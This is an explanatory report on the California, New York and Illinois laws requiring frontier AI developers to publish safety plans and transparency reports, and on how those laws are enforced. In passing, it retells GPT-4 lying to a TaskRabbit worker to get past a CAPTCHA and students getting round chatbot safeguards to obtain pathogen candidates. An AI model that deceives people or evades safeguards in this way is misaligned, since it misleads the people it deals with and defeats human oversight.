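# State laws that require AI safety plans and pre-deployment testing, and whether companies comply

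## What is an AI safety plan law, and which states have one?

An AI safety plan law requires the largest AI developers to write, publish, and follow a plan for assessing and limiting the risk that their models contribute to a catastrophe. California passed the first one in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own with nearly the same definitions. All three laws list the subjects a plan must cover, but each company decides what to promise on each subject and which tests to run on a model before releasing it.

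### Which models, and which dangers

The laws reach only a few companies. Their main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model and that, with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under these laws, a frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad set of data for use in many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts later rounds of training towards the computing total, as does California's law.

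Outsiders have to estimate how many companies the law covers, and their estimates disagree. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses public estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above the law's size threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That would leave two companies. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because a developer is covered as soon as it starts training a model of that size, whether or not anyone outside the company knows about it.

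"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't cover deepfakes, biased decisions or lost jobs.

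Pre-deployment testing is an attempt to find out before release whether a model can do any of these things and whether its safeguards hold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis of California's bill, retells a well-known example from the testing of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The model ran into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out, and tried to hire a person through the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get past it. When asked whether it was a bot, the model answered that it was a human with impaired vision. The test bears on whether a model could escape human control, because GPT-4 looked for a way around a barrier against machines and deceived a stranger while doing so.

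In a test of safeguards, by contrast, the tester already suspects that the model can provide dangerous information and tries to get it to do so. The committee's analysis also describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used various chatbots to see how much they could help someone without specialist training cause a pandemic. The students got round the safeguards and had four candidate pathogens within an hour.

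Neither result determines what a company should do next. Someone has to decide which tests to run, what result counts as too dangerous, what protections follow, and who may approve the release. A safety plan records those decisions. The statutes call it a "frontier AI framework" and define it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". One company's plan might commit it to hold back any model that gives novices expert-level help with a pathogen until outside testers have failed to break its refusals. Another company might set a higher threshold or use no outside testers. Both could comply, because the California bill, as the committee reads it, does not prescribe particular standards.

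### From company promise to statute

AI companies wrote safety plans before any law required them. In May 2024, around an international summit in Seoul, leading developers (20 of them, by CSIS's count) signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a pledge to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks. On the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a scorecard cited by CSIS that grades how well companies kept these commitments, Anthropic got a B– and the other leading developers got a C or worse. SaferAI, which rates risk management at companies with published plans, gave the best of them 34 percent. The graders chose their own criteria, so the scores deserve some caution. But even without the scores, legislators had a reason to want firmer rules, because a company could drop a voluntary promise whenever it became expensive.

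California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047 by State Senator Scott Wiener, went well beyond turning the promises into law. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training, a developer would have had to set up safety protocols and cybersecurity protections and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and the bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set the audit standards. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first offense and 30% for a repeat offense.

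The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also objected that it ignored where a system was used and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. But he wrote in the same message that "safety protocols must be adopted" and accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He asked for a law based on better evidence.

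To get that evidence he turned to three academics and policy experts: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June 2025, set out eight principles but endorsed no bill. It summed up its approach as "trust but verify", a phrase from Cold War arms control.

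The California experts recommend trusting the AI industry by building on what it already knows and does, while also verifying its safety claims. Verification starts with a legal duty to publish information about safety practices and testing before release. It also requires whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and a system for reporting problems after release. The experts base their reasoning on older industries. Tobacco companies knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it, and AI developers also have the best information about the risks of their own products. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes the experts as calling both transparency and independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare".

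Senator Wiener's second bill, SB 53, kept the transparency requirements of SB 1047 but much less of its independent assessment. Early versions required independent audits from 2030, set a maximum penalty of $10 million, and let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Amendments removed the audits, cut the penalty to $1 million per violation, and replaced the attorney general's power with a requirement that the California Department of Technology recommend new definitions to the legislature each year from 2027. SB 53 also leaves out SB 1047's kill switch, pre-training duties and penalties tied to computing cost, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The remaining verification measures protect whistleblowers, require developers to report serious incidents to the state, ban false statements about risk, and require developers to disclose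 how far third parties took part in the assessments. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. He had objected to the earlier bill because it selected models by size. SB 53 does the same, and it adds a revenue test that exempts even more of the smaller developers from the main duties. The large difference is that SB 53 demands much less of developers, which suggests that this burden mattered more to the outcome than his veto message indicated.

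### Three laws and some pending bills

Legislators elsewhere had drawn a similar lesson from the veto of SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, and centered on published safety protocols.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. The New York bill was tougher than SB 53. It would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, but only after agreeing changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance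 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill placed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act into line with SB 53.

Illinois became the third state with an AI safety plan law when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. As he signed it, he complained that Congress "ought to be passing similar legislation", WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports. California and New York had both dropped the idea of requiring independent audits. Illinois is the first state to require them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

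| State | Law | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |

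California, New York and Illinois each require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its plan. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois statute both repeat California's verbs in the same order. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the three laws as an apparently deliberate set, to which New York added an oversight office and Illinois added the audit. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the result a de facto national standard because developers sell the same models across the country. For safety plans, that is still a forecast, since two of the three states' requirements have not taken effect.

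Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills, but neither had passed when CSIS closed its survey in June 2026. The Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds and no mandatory audit. Michigan's House Bill 4668, by contrast, would require a third-party assessment. It would apply to developers that spent over $5 million on computing for a single model, and over $100 million across all models in the previous 12 months. CSIS judged the Michigan bill far from final approval and thought the third-party requirement might be dropped, as it was in California.

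The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would change an existing law to require the state's new AI office to set minimum standards for safety plans by July 2028. Senator Gounardes, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, introduced the bill on 15 May 2026, and in June it was still in the Senate's internet and technology committee.

### Why let a company write its own plan?

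The three state laws are a clear case of what scholars of regulation call management-based regulation, a method that long predates AI. It requires a firm to study its own hazards, write down how it will control them, and follow what it has written. By contrast, other kinds of regulation tell a factory which filter to fit to its chimney or how much smoke may come out of it.

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Singer and others, defends SB 53 on the ground that frontier AI companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, so the law can sensibly let them design their own practices. No state agency has trained a frontier model, nor could one simply adopt established tests, since AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation as of 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

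The other argument for transparency is that AI changes quickly. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls transparency the right place to start when a technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model. A version of New York's RAISE Act then singled out "distilled" models, which learn from the output of a larger one. CSIS points out that the next small and powerful model might come from some other technique and escape the rule. The final text has no such clause. Tests written into law can become outdated in the same way. A law that required a CAPTCHA test in 2023 would have been checking for the wrong thing by 2026, when, as Ziosi notes, models were finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws.

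Ziosi and colleagues add a longer-term reason, which they call the evidence dilemma. If a state acts early, it may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see published plans and test results as a way out because the next legislature can use them as evidence. The argument is reasonable, though it comes from people close to the policy. Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 California report, and Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and contributed to this one, has since gone to work for Anthropic.

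These arguments support avoiding detailed rules more than they support relying on the plans. If a state knows too little to write the tests, it also knows too little to tell a demanding plan from a lax one that uses the same vocabulary. Each company also writes the check it has to pass. CSIS quotes Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who worked on the European Union's code of practice for these models, as objecting that companies should not "grade their own homework".

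These laws could fail in two ways, and fixing one would not fix the other. A company could write a plan that requires little of it. The law may encourage this, because a company is legally bound by its own plan and could be caught breaking any specific promise in it. Or a company could write a good plan and quietly fail to follow it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, emphasizes the second problem. It argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement would have to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group made this prediction in November 2025, before the law took effect.

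Much is still left to the developer, as the case of Claude Mythos shows. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public, because of its ability to find security flaws in software, and gave access only to a limited set of vetted organizations. CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have released the model for commercial reasons. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, a company that judges its own model too dangerous must withhold it only if its plan requires that.

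Whether self-written plans lead to real checking therefore depends on what companies do. Of the three laws, only California's has been in force long enough to show an effect, and it has been in force for only eleven months. New York's begins on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will not require a safety plan until a year later.

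## What must a company do before it releases a model?

Before a large frontier developer releases a new model, California's law requires it to have published a safety plan and followed it. By the day of release, it must also publish a transparency report summarizing the results of its risk assessments. The state doesn't choose the tests, set a passing score, or forbid the release of a model that scores badly. New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same rules.

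### Who has which duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places some duties on companies too small to need a safety plan. Any company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", regardless of revenue. It must publish a basic report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must also write and follow a safety plan and publish summaries of their risk assessments.

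A model can cross the threshold in stages because later rounds of training count towards the computing total. Suppose a developer uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations to train a model and another 0.2 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 crosses the threshold, although neither stage does alone. A company that only fine-tunes someone else's model is probably exempt, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to cross the threshold. But the law also counts the original training run towards a modified model's total, so the exemption is open to some dispute.

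A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027, and SB 53 gives it no grace period to write its plan.

### What the plan must cover

A safety plan under SB 53 must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, five of which concern testing or what the company does with the results.

| | Subject | Concerns testing? |
|---|---|---|
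| 1 | Building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the plan | No |
| 2 | Setting and assessing thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk | Yes: risk thresholds and assessments |
| 3 | Applying mitigations based on the results of those assessments | Yes: mitigations |
| 4 | Reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company | Yes: review before deployment |
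| 5 | Using third parties to assess the risks and whether the mitigations work | Yes: outside evaluators |
| 6 | Updating the plan, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report | No |
| 7 | Protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering | No |
| 8 | Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | No |
| 9 | Internal governance to make sure these processes happen | No |
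| 10 | Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including a model getting around oversight | Yes: assessment of internal use |

Subjects 2 to 4 follow the order of a release decision. The company decides which abilities would be dangerous, checks whether the model has them, adds protections to match, and reviews the whole record before release. The thresholds may have several tiers. For example, a company worried about cyberattacks might set a lower tier at finding flaws in small programs and a higher one, with stricter safeguards, at breaking into a well-defended network without help. SB 53 has no list of dangerous abilities beyond its definition of catastrophic risk, and it doesn't set the thresholds.

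The word "approaches" gives companies a lot of freedom. A company meets the requirement on outside evaluators if its plan promises independent testing of every model. Under the law's wording, it also seems to comply if the plan explains that it uses outsiders only in unusual cases. It is less clear whether refusing to use them at all would count as an approach to "using third parties." Companies have similar freedom over standards, because SB 53 requires them to describe how they build standards into their plans but doesn't name any they must adopt.

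A company must publish a new transparency report whenever it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but SB 53 doesn't define the phrase. Under subject 6, each large developer explains in its own plan how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so a company that counts fewer modifications as substantial will publish fewer reports.

The company can also change the plan. It must review the plan at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. No state official has to approve the change or accept the justification, and the new plan may be weaker than the old one. Read literally, this rule would let a company relax a threshold, release a model under the relaxed plan, and publish that plan up to a month later. The company would still have to publish a transparency report on the day of release, and it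 could not use the report to mislead readers about whether it had followed its plan.

### What the company publishes on release day

The transparency report is due before or when the company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to provide only basic product information, none of which concerns danger. The report must include the company's website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

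A large frontier developer must add four summaries:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its plan
- the results of those assessments
- how far third-party evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to fulfill the plan for this model

Companies can include this information in a system card or model card, the technical documents that developers often publish with a model, so they don't have to produce a separate document.

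A summary doesn't have to include the test questions, the raw results or enough about the methods for someone else to repeat the work. A company that used no third-party evaluators can lawfully say so. The company may also redact the report or the plan to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

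The deadline lets a company publish the report and the model at the same time, so outsiders may have no chance to question its assessments before the model is in use.

A company's duties before release depend largely on what counts as deployment. SB 53 defines it as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so a release to a few selected customers counts. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, such as sharing it with outside testers. The company's own use of the model doesn't count either, however extensive.

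A large frontier developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. A company could use a powerful model internally for half a year without publishing a transparency report on it.

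### Does the law order any tests?

SB 53 requires a company to describe its own method of assessing risk and then to follow it. The passage on safety plans mentions testing only as something the plan must describe. The act doesn't require a particular test, name a benchmark, set a minimum number of tests, specify how hard testers must try to break a model's safeguards, or define a passing result.

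In practice, however, SB 53 pushes a large developer to finish some assessment by release day. The developer's plan has to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and its transparency report has to summarize the assessments made under the plan and their results. A developer that had assessed nothing would struggle to write either document. The company still decides what the assessment consists of, and its plan might allow it to rely on results from an earlier model when the new one is only slightly more capable.

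No provision of SB 53 prohibits a release because of what the tests found. The closest is subject 4, which requires the plan to describe how the company reviews its assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" but doesn't require any particular decision. A release is prohibited only if the company's own plan rules it out. A company that commits in its plan not to release a model above a certain threshold breaks the law by releasing one. If it commits only to having senior managers consider further safeguards, they can reject those safeguards and the company can still release the model lawfully. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer the weaker commitment.

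SB 53's ban on false statements applies whatever a company's plan contains. A company may release a model whose tests went badly, but it may not claim that the tests went well. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties in place, so a company that fully followed its plan could still be sued under another law if its model caused harm.

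The legislature seems to have intended all this. Its findings state that it meant "to create more transparency", and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. The legislature also wrote that companies are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice in the contents of their transparency reports. In another finding, it called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The final text fits that finding less well, because the act sets no standard form for the risk summaries and lets each company choose what it measures, so two companies could comply fully and publish results that nobody can compare.

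### The same duties in New York and Illinois

The Illinois act and the amended New York act (full text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*) both repeat California's ten subjects and four summaries. They differ mainly in their dates and in what a company must file with the state.

| Duty of a large frontier developer | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety plan on the ten subjects | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027, described "in detail" | From 1 January 2028 |
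| Review the plan yearly and publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Yes | Yes | Yes, once a plan is due |
| Publish a transparency report by release day | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule, apparently with the state's agreement |
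| File a disclosure statement | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Hire an independent auditor | No | No | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Run particular tests or use outside testers | No | No | No |
| Withhold a model that poses too much risk | Only if its plan requires it | Only if its plan requires it | Only if its plan requires it |

All three states also require reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two.

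California and New York require plans to cover the same ten subjects. A California plan must describe how the company "approaches" them, while a New York plan must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. A vague plan might therefore satisfy California but not New York. It isn't yet clear how much detail is enough, because the New York act doesn't specify it and no company has had to comply. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a client alert by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the two states require identical plans, but that is true only of the subjects.

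New York's act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. SB 53 has no such territorial limit, so Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply to developers outside California.

The disclosure statement is the only document whose absence can make a release unlawful in New York or Illinois, whatever the company's plan contains. In both states, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the program's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and includes nothing about the model's safety. A company could therefore be barred from releasing a harmless model because it hadn't filed its ownership details, and could release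 a dangerous one once its paperwork was in order.

New York's act also differs in that it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. The office could later require companies to send it their plans, for instance. But the New York State Senate's examples of such rules all concern information, so the office would probably struggle to use this power to order particular tests.

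The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirements for a safety plan and an audit start on 1 January 2028. The yearly review of the plan has to wait for the plan. The disclosure statement has its own start date of 1 January 2027. The act sets no separate dates for the transparency report, the internal-use summaries, the incident reports or the ban on false statements, so they start when the act takes effect. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that "certain obligations", including the audit, start a year after the act takes effect. Morrison Foerster also puts the safety plan in 2028, which matches the act's text.

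Throughout 2027, a company in Illinois must summarize the assessments it made under its safety plan, although Illinois won't require it to have a plan until 2028. This gap is less serious because a plan written for California fits the Illinois definition. The clause that penalizes a company for breaking "its own" plan also isn't delayed until 2028, so Illinois could arguably enforce a California plan a year before it requires companies to have one.

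### What New York removed

New York's original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The replacement text does not include that ban. This is a bigger change than the three listed in Morrison Foerster's alert on the amendment, which are a revenue test for large developers, lower penalties and a later start.

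"Critical harm" meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a serious crime if a human did it. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety measures could have prevented or reduced the harm.

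Under this rule, a company could not have protected itself just by following its own plan. The attorney general could have argued that a release was unreasonably risky even if every test in the plan had gone well, and could have asked a court for an order as well as a penalty. The original bill gave the state a standard that the company hadn't written, though it didn't prescribe specific tests or a pass mark either.

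The original bill also required a company to "implement appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk. The protections in its plan had to be reasonable and, if successfully implemented, had to appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm, so a company could have broken this rule by writing a weak plan. The amended act requires a plan to describe the company's methods in detail but doesn't require those methods to be effective.

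The original act also set much more detailed requirements for testing. The plan had to describe in detail how the company would test for unreasonable risk. It also had to cover whether the model could escape control, and whether someone could make it more dangerous by misusing it, modifying it, running it with more computing power, combining it with other software or using it to build another frontier model. As far as reasonably possible, the company had to record its tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. It had to keep those records while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. The amended act has no equivalent requirement for test records.

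The amended act also narrows the definition of "deploy". The original bill included a company's own use of a model, except for training, development, evaluation or complying with the law. Before using a new model in its own business, a company would have had to meet the same conditions as for a public release, including the ban on unreasonable risk. The amended act uses California's definition, which covers only making a model available to third parties.

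A real weakness of the original bill was that it never defined "unreasonable risk", so a company about to release a model could not have known for certain where a court would draw the line. Governor Hochul's complaint about a lack of specificity fits this clause well. She and the legislature removed the standard altogether, although they could have addressed the problem by defining the term or having the new office issue guidance.

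The original bill required companies to publish their plans but let them keep their test results private. The amendment requires them to publish summaries of the results by release day, send summaries on internal use to the state, and register with an office that can write further rules. However, it removed the requirement to keep records that would let an expert check the results.

The stricter version may have been law for a few days. It was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after Hochul signed it. Eight days later, she signed the amendment that moved the start to 1 January 2027. Descriptions of the original text are still in circulation, which has caused some confusion. For example, AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, summarizes the act as "prohibiting deployments that pose critical harm risks", which was accurate only before the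 amendment.

### One release in three states

Suppose a company had $600 million in revenue in 2026. On 15 March 2027, it releases a general-purpose model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, to customers in California, New York and Illinois. The model is a frontier model because its training used twice the threshold number of operations, and the company is a large frontier developer because of its revenue in the previous calendar year.

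In California, the company must publish a safety plan by 1 January 2027. If it was already training frontier models and its revenue also passed $500 million in 2025, the plan was due by 1 January 2026. Before 15 March, it must carry out the assessments, mitigations and reviews its plan promises for a new model. By 15 March, it must publish the transparency report, including the four risk summaries. If it has assessed the risks of using the model internally, it must send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on its own schedule.

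In New York, the company needs a plan from 1 January 2027 and must publish the same kind of report by 15 March. It can use its California documents for both if the plan is detailed enough. It must also have a disclosure statement on file from 1 January if its engineers are developing the model in Manhattan that month, or by the release if its only connection with the state is its customers. The company sends its summaries on internal use to the new office.

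Illinois requires the company to file a separate disclosure statement, and makes the same distinction between developing a model in the state and only selling it there. By 15 March the company must publish its transparency report with the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which the act doesn't define. Illinois's own requirements to have a safety plan and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028.

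Suppose that in February the company's testers find that the model can give a novice expert-level help with a dangerous pathogen. None of the three laws forbids the March release because of that finding alone. If the company promised in its plan to withhold such a model, releasing it would break the law in California and New York, and arguably in Illinois. If the company promised only a review by senior managers, it can hold the review, summarize the finding in its report and release the model on schedule. Under New York's original bill, the attorney general could have sued over the release in either case.

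The company's duties depend on its revenue as well as on the danger its model poses. If it had taken in $400 million instead of $600 million, it would not have needed a safety plan in any of the three states, and its transparency report would not have had to discuss any risk, including the pathogen. It still could not legally have made misleading claims about the risk.

### A chatbot law that does order an assessment

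On 10 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, a California law that protects children who use companion chatbots. These are AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. The law is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025. In *A Victory for Children*, the office of Senator Steve Padilla, one of the bill's authors, blames Raine's death on "coaching by ChatGPT". The bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4.

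From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use its companion chatbot must "perform and document a comprehensive risk assessment" before it makes a new or substantially modified version available in California. The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, lists the harms in question:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm
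- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy
- illegal discrimination

The company must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" any risk to children that it finds, and document those as well.

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it approaches assessment, while SB 1119 requires the company to carry out the assessment. SB 1119 also imposes the duty to mitigate directly, so a company can't reduce that duty by rewriting its own policy. It defines a substantial modification as an update that "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance, whereas SB 53 leaves the definition to each developer's plan.

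The law still doesn't prescribe a test or a pass mark. The company must summarize "any evaluation" it has made of each harm and describe its methods in general terms, citing the public benchmarks and research it consulted. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it has to justify why it ran no other evaluations. SB 53 lacks even this modest requirement, so a frontier developer that tested for biological weapons risk with one public set of questions would not have to explain why it ran no other tests.

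SB 1119 is far more specific about the product. By default, a child may use the chatbot for no more than an hour without a break and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not send push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behavior, such as encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child and claiming to be conscious. According to National Law Review, a company must have its first outside audit by 1 January 2029 or the day before it first offers a companion chatbot to the public, whichever is later. It needs another audit before any substantial modification that increases the risk to children.

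Legislators probably found these rules easier to write than rules on catastrophic risk. A time limit or a ban on romantic role-play doesn't require an advanced science of evaluation, and legislators could point to a child who had died. Nobody has yet seen a frontier model contribute to a pandemic, and experts disagree about which tests would reveal that one could. Even so, SB 1119 shows that California can directly require companies to assess and mitigate risks while letting them choose the tests, and SB 53 could have done the same.

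The two laws can apply to the same product. If the $600 million company built a companion chatbot for teenagers on its new model, it could offer the chatbot in March 2027 without the assessment SB 1119 requires. A substantially modified version released after 1 July would need one. SB 1119 accepts an assessment made for another law only if its scope and effect are substantially similar. A study of whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon would probably not cover the risk of emotional harm to teenagers.

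## Who enforces a company's own safety plan, and with what powers?

In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general enforces a company's safety plan by suing for a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. No state official has to check whether a company is following its plan. An attorney general will probably hear of a breach only if the company reports it, an employee comes forward, or an outsider spots it in the company's published documents.

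### How a promise becomes binding

California's act requires a large frontier developer to "comply with" the plan it publishes and sets a penalty for one that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York and Illinois use the same words. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone was hurt. If a plan promises outside testers two weeks with every new model before release, a company that gives them one week has broken the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

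For large frontier developers, the ban on any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk also covers statements about whether they have implemented and followed their plans. The company that cut its testers' time would therefore commit a second violation if it wrote in its transparency report that it had followed its plan.

A false statement is exempt from the ban only if it was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". A manager who sincerely believed that the testers had two weeks, but never asked them, would probably meet the first condition but not the second. The defense applies only to statements, so a company that breaks its plan by honest mistake has still broken the law, although the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

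The penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, so none of the three acts sets a civil penalty for a smaller frontier developer that makes a misleading statement or fails to report a critical safety incident.

### How a company can change its plan

A company can remove a commitment from its plan at the yearly review or any other time, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that this lets a company discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy", even at the expense of public safety.

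That is true for future releases, but a new plan presumably doesn't excuse a breach of the old one. The company in the example has complied if it cuts the testing period in its plan to one week before it releases a model after one week of testing, but it has broken the law if it releases the model first. Companies have 30 days to publish a changed plan, so outsiders may be unable to tell which happened. The acts don't require a company to record when it changed its plan, so an attorney general might need internal emails to find out.

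The duty to give reasons offers some protection. A company's reasons are statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so the ban on misleading statements should apply to them. A company that cited new evidence when its real reason was to meet a launch date would risk a penalty. Publishing no reasons is a clear violation, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists it among the violations that employees can report with legal protection.

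### Who can sue, and for how much

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue for a penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| General private right to sue | No | No | No |
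| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
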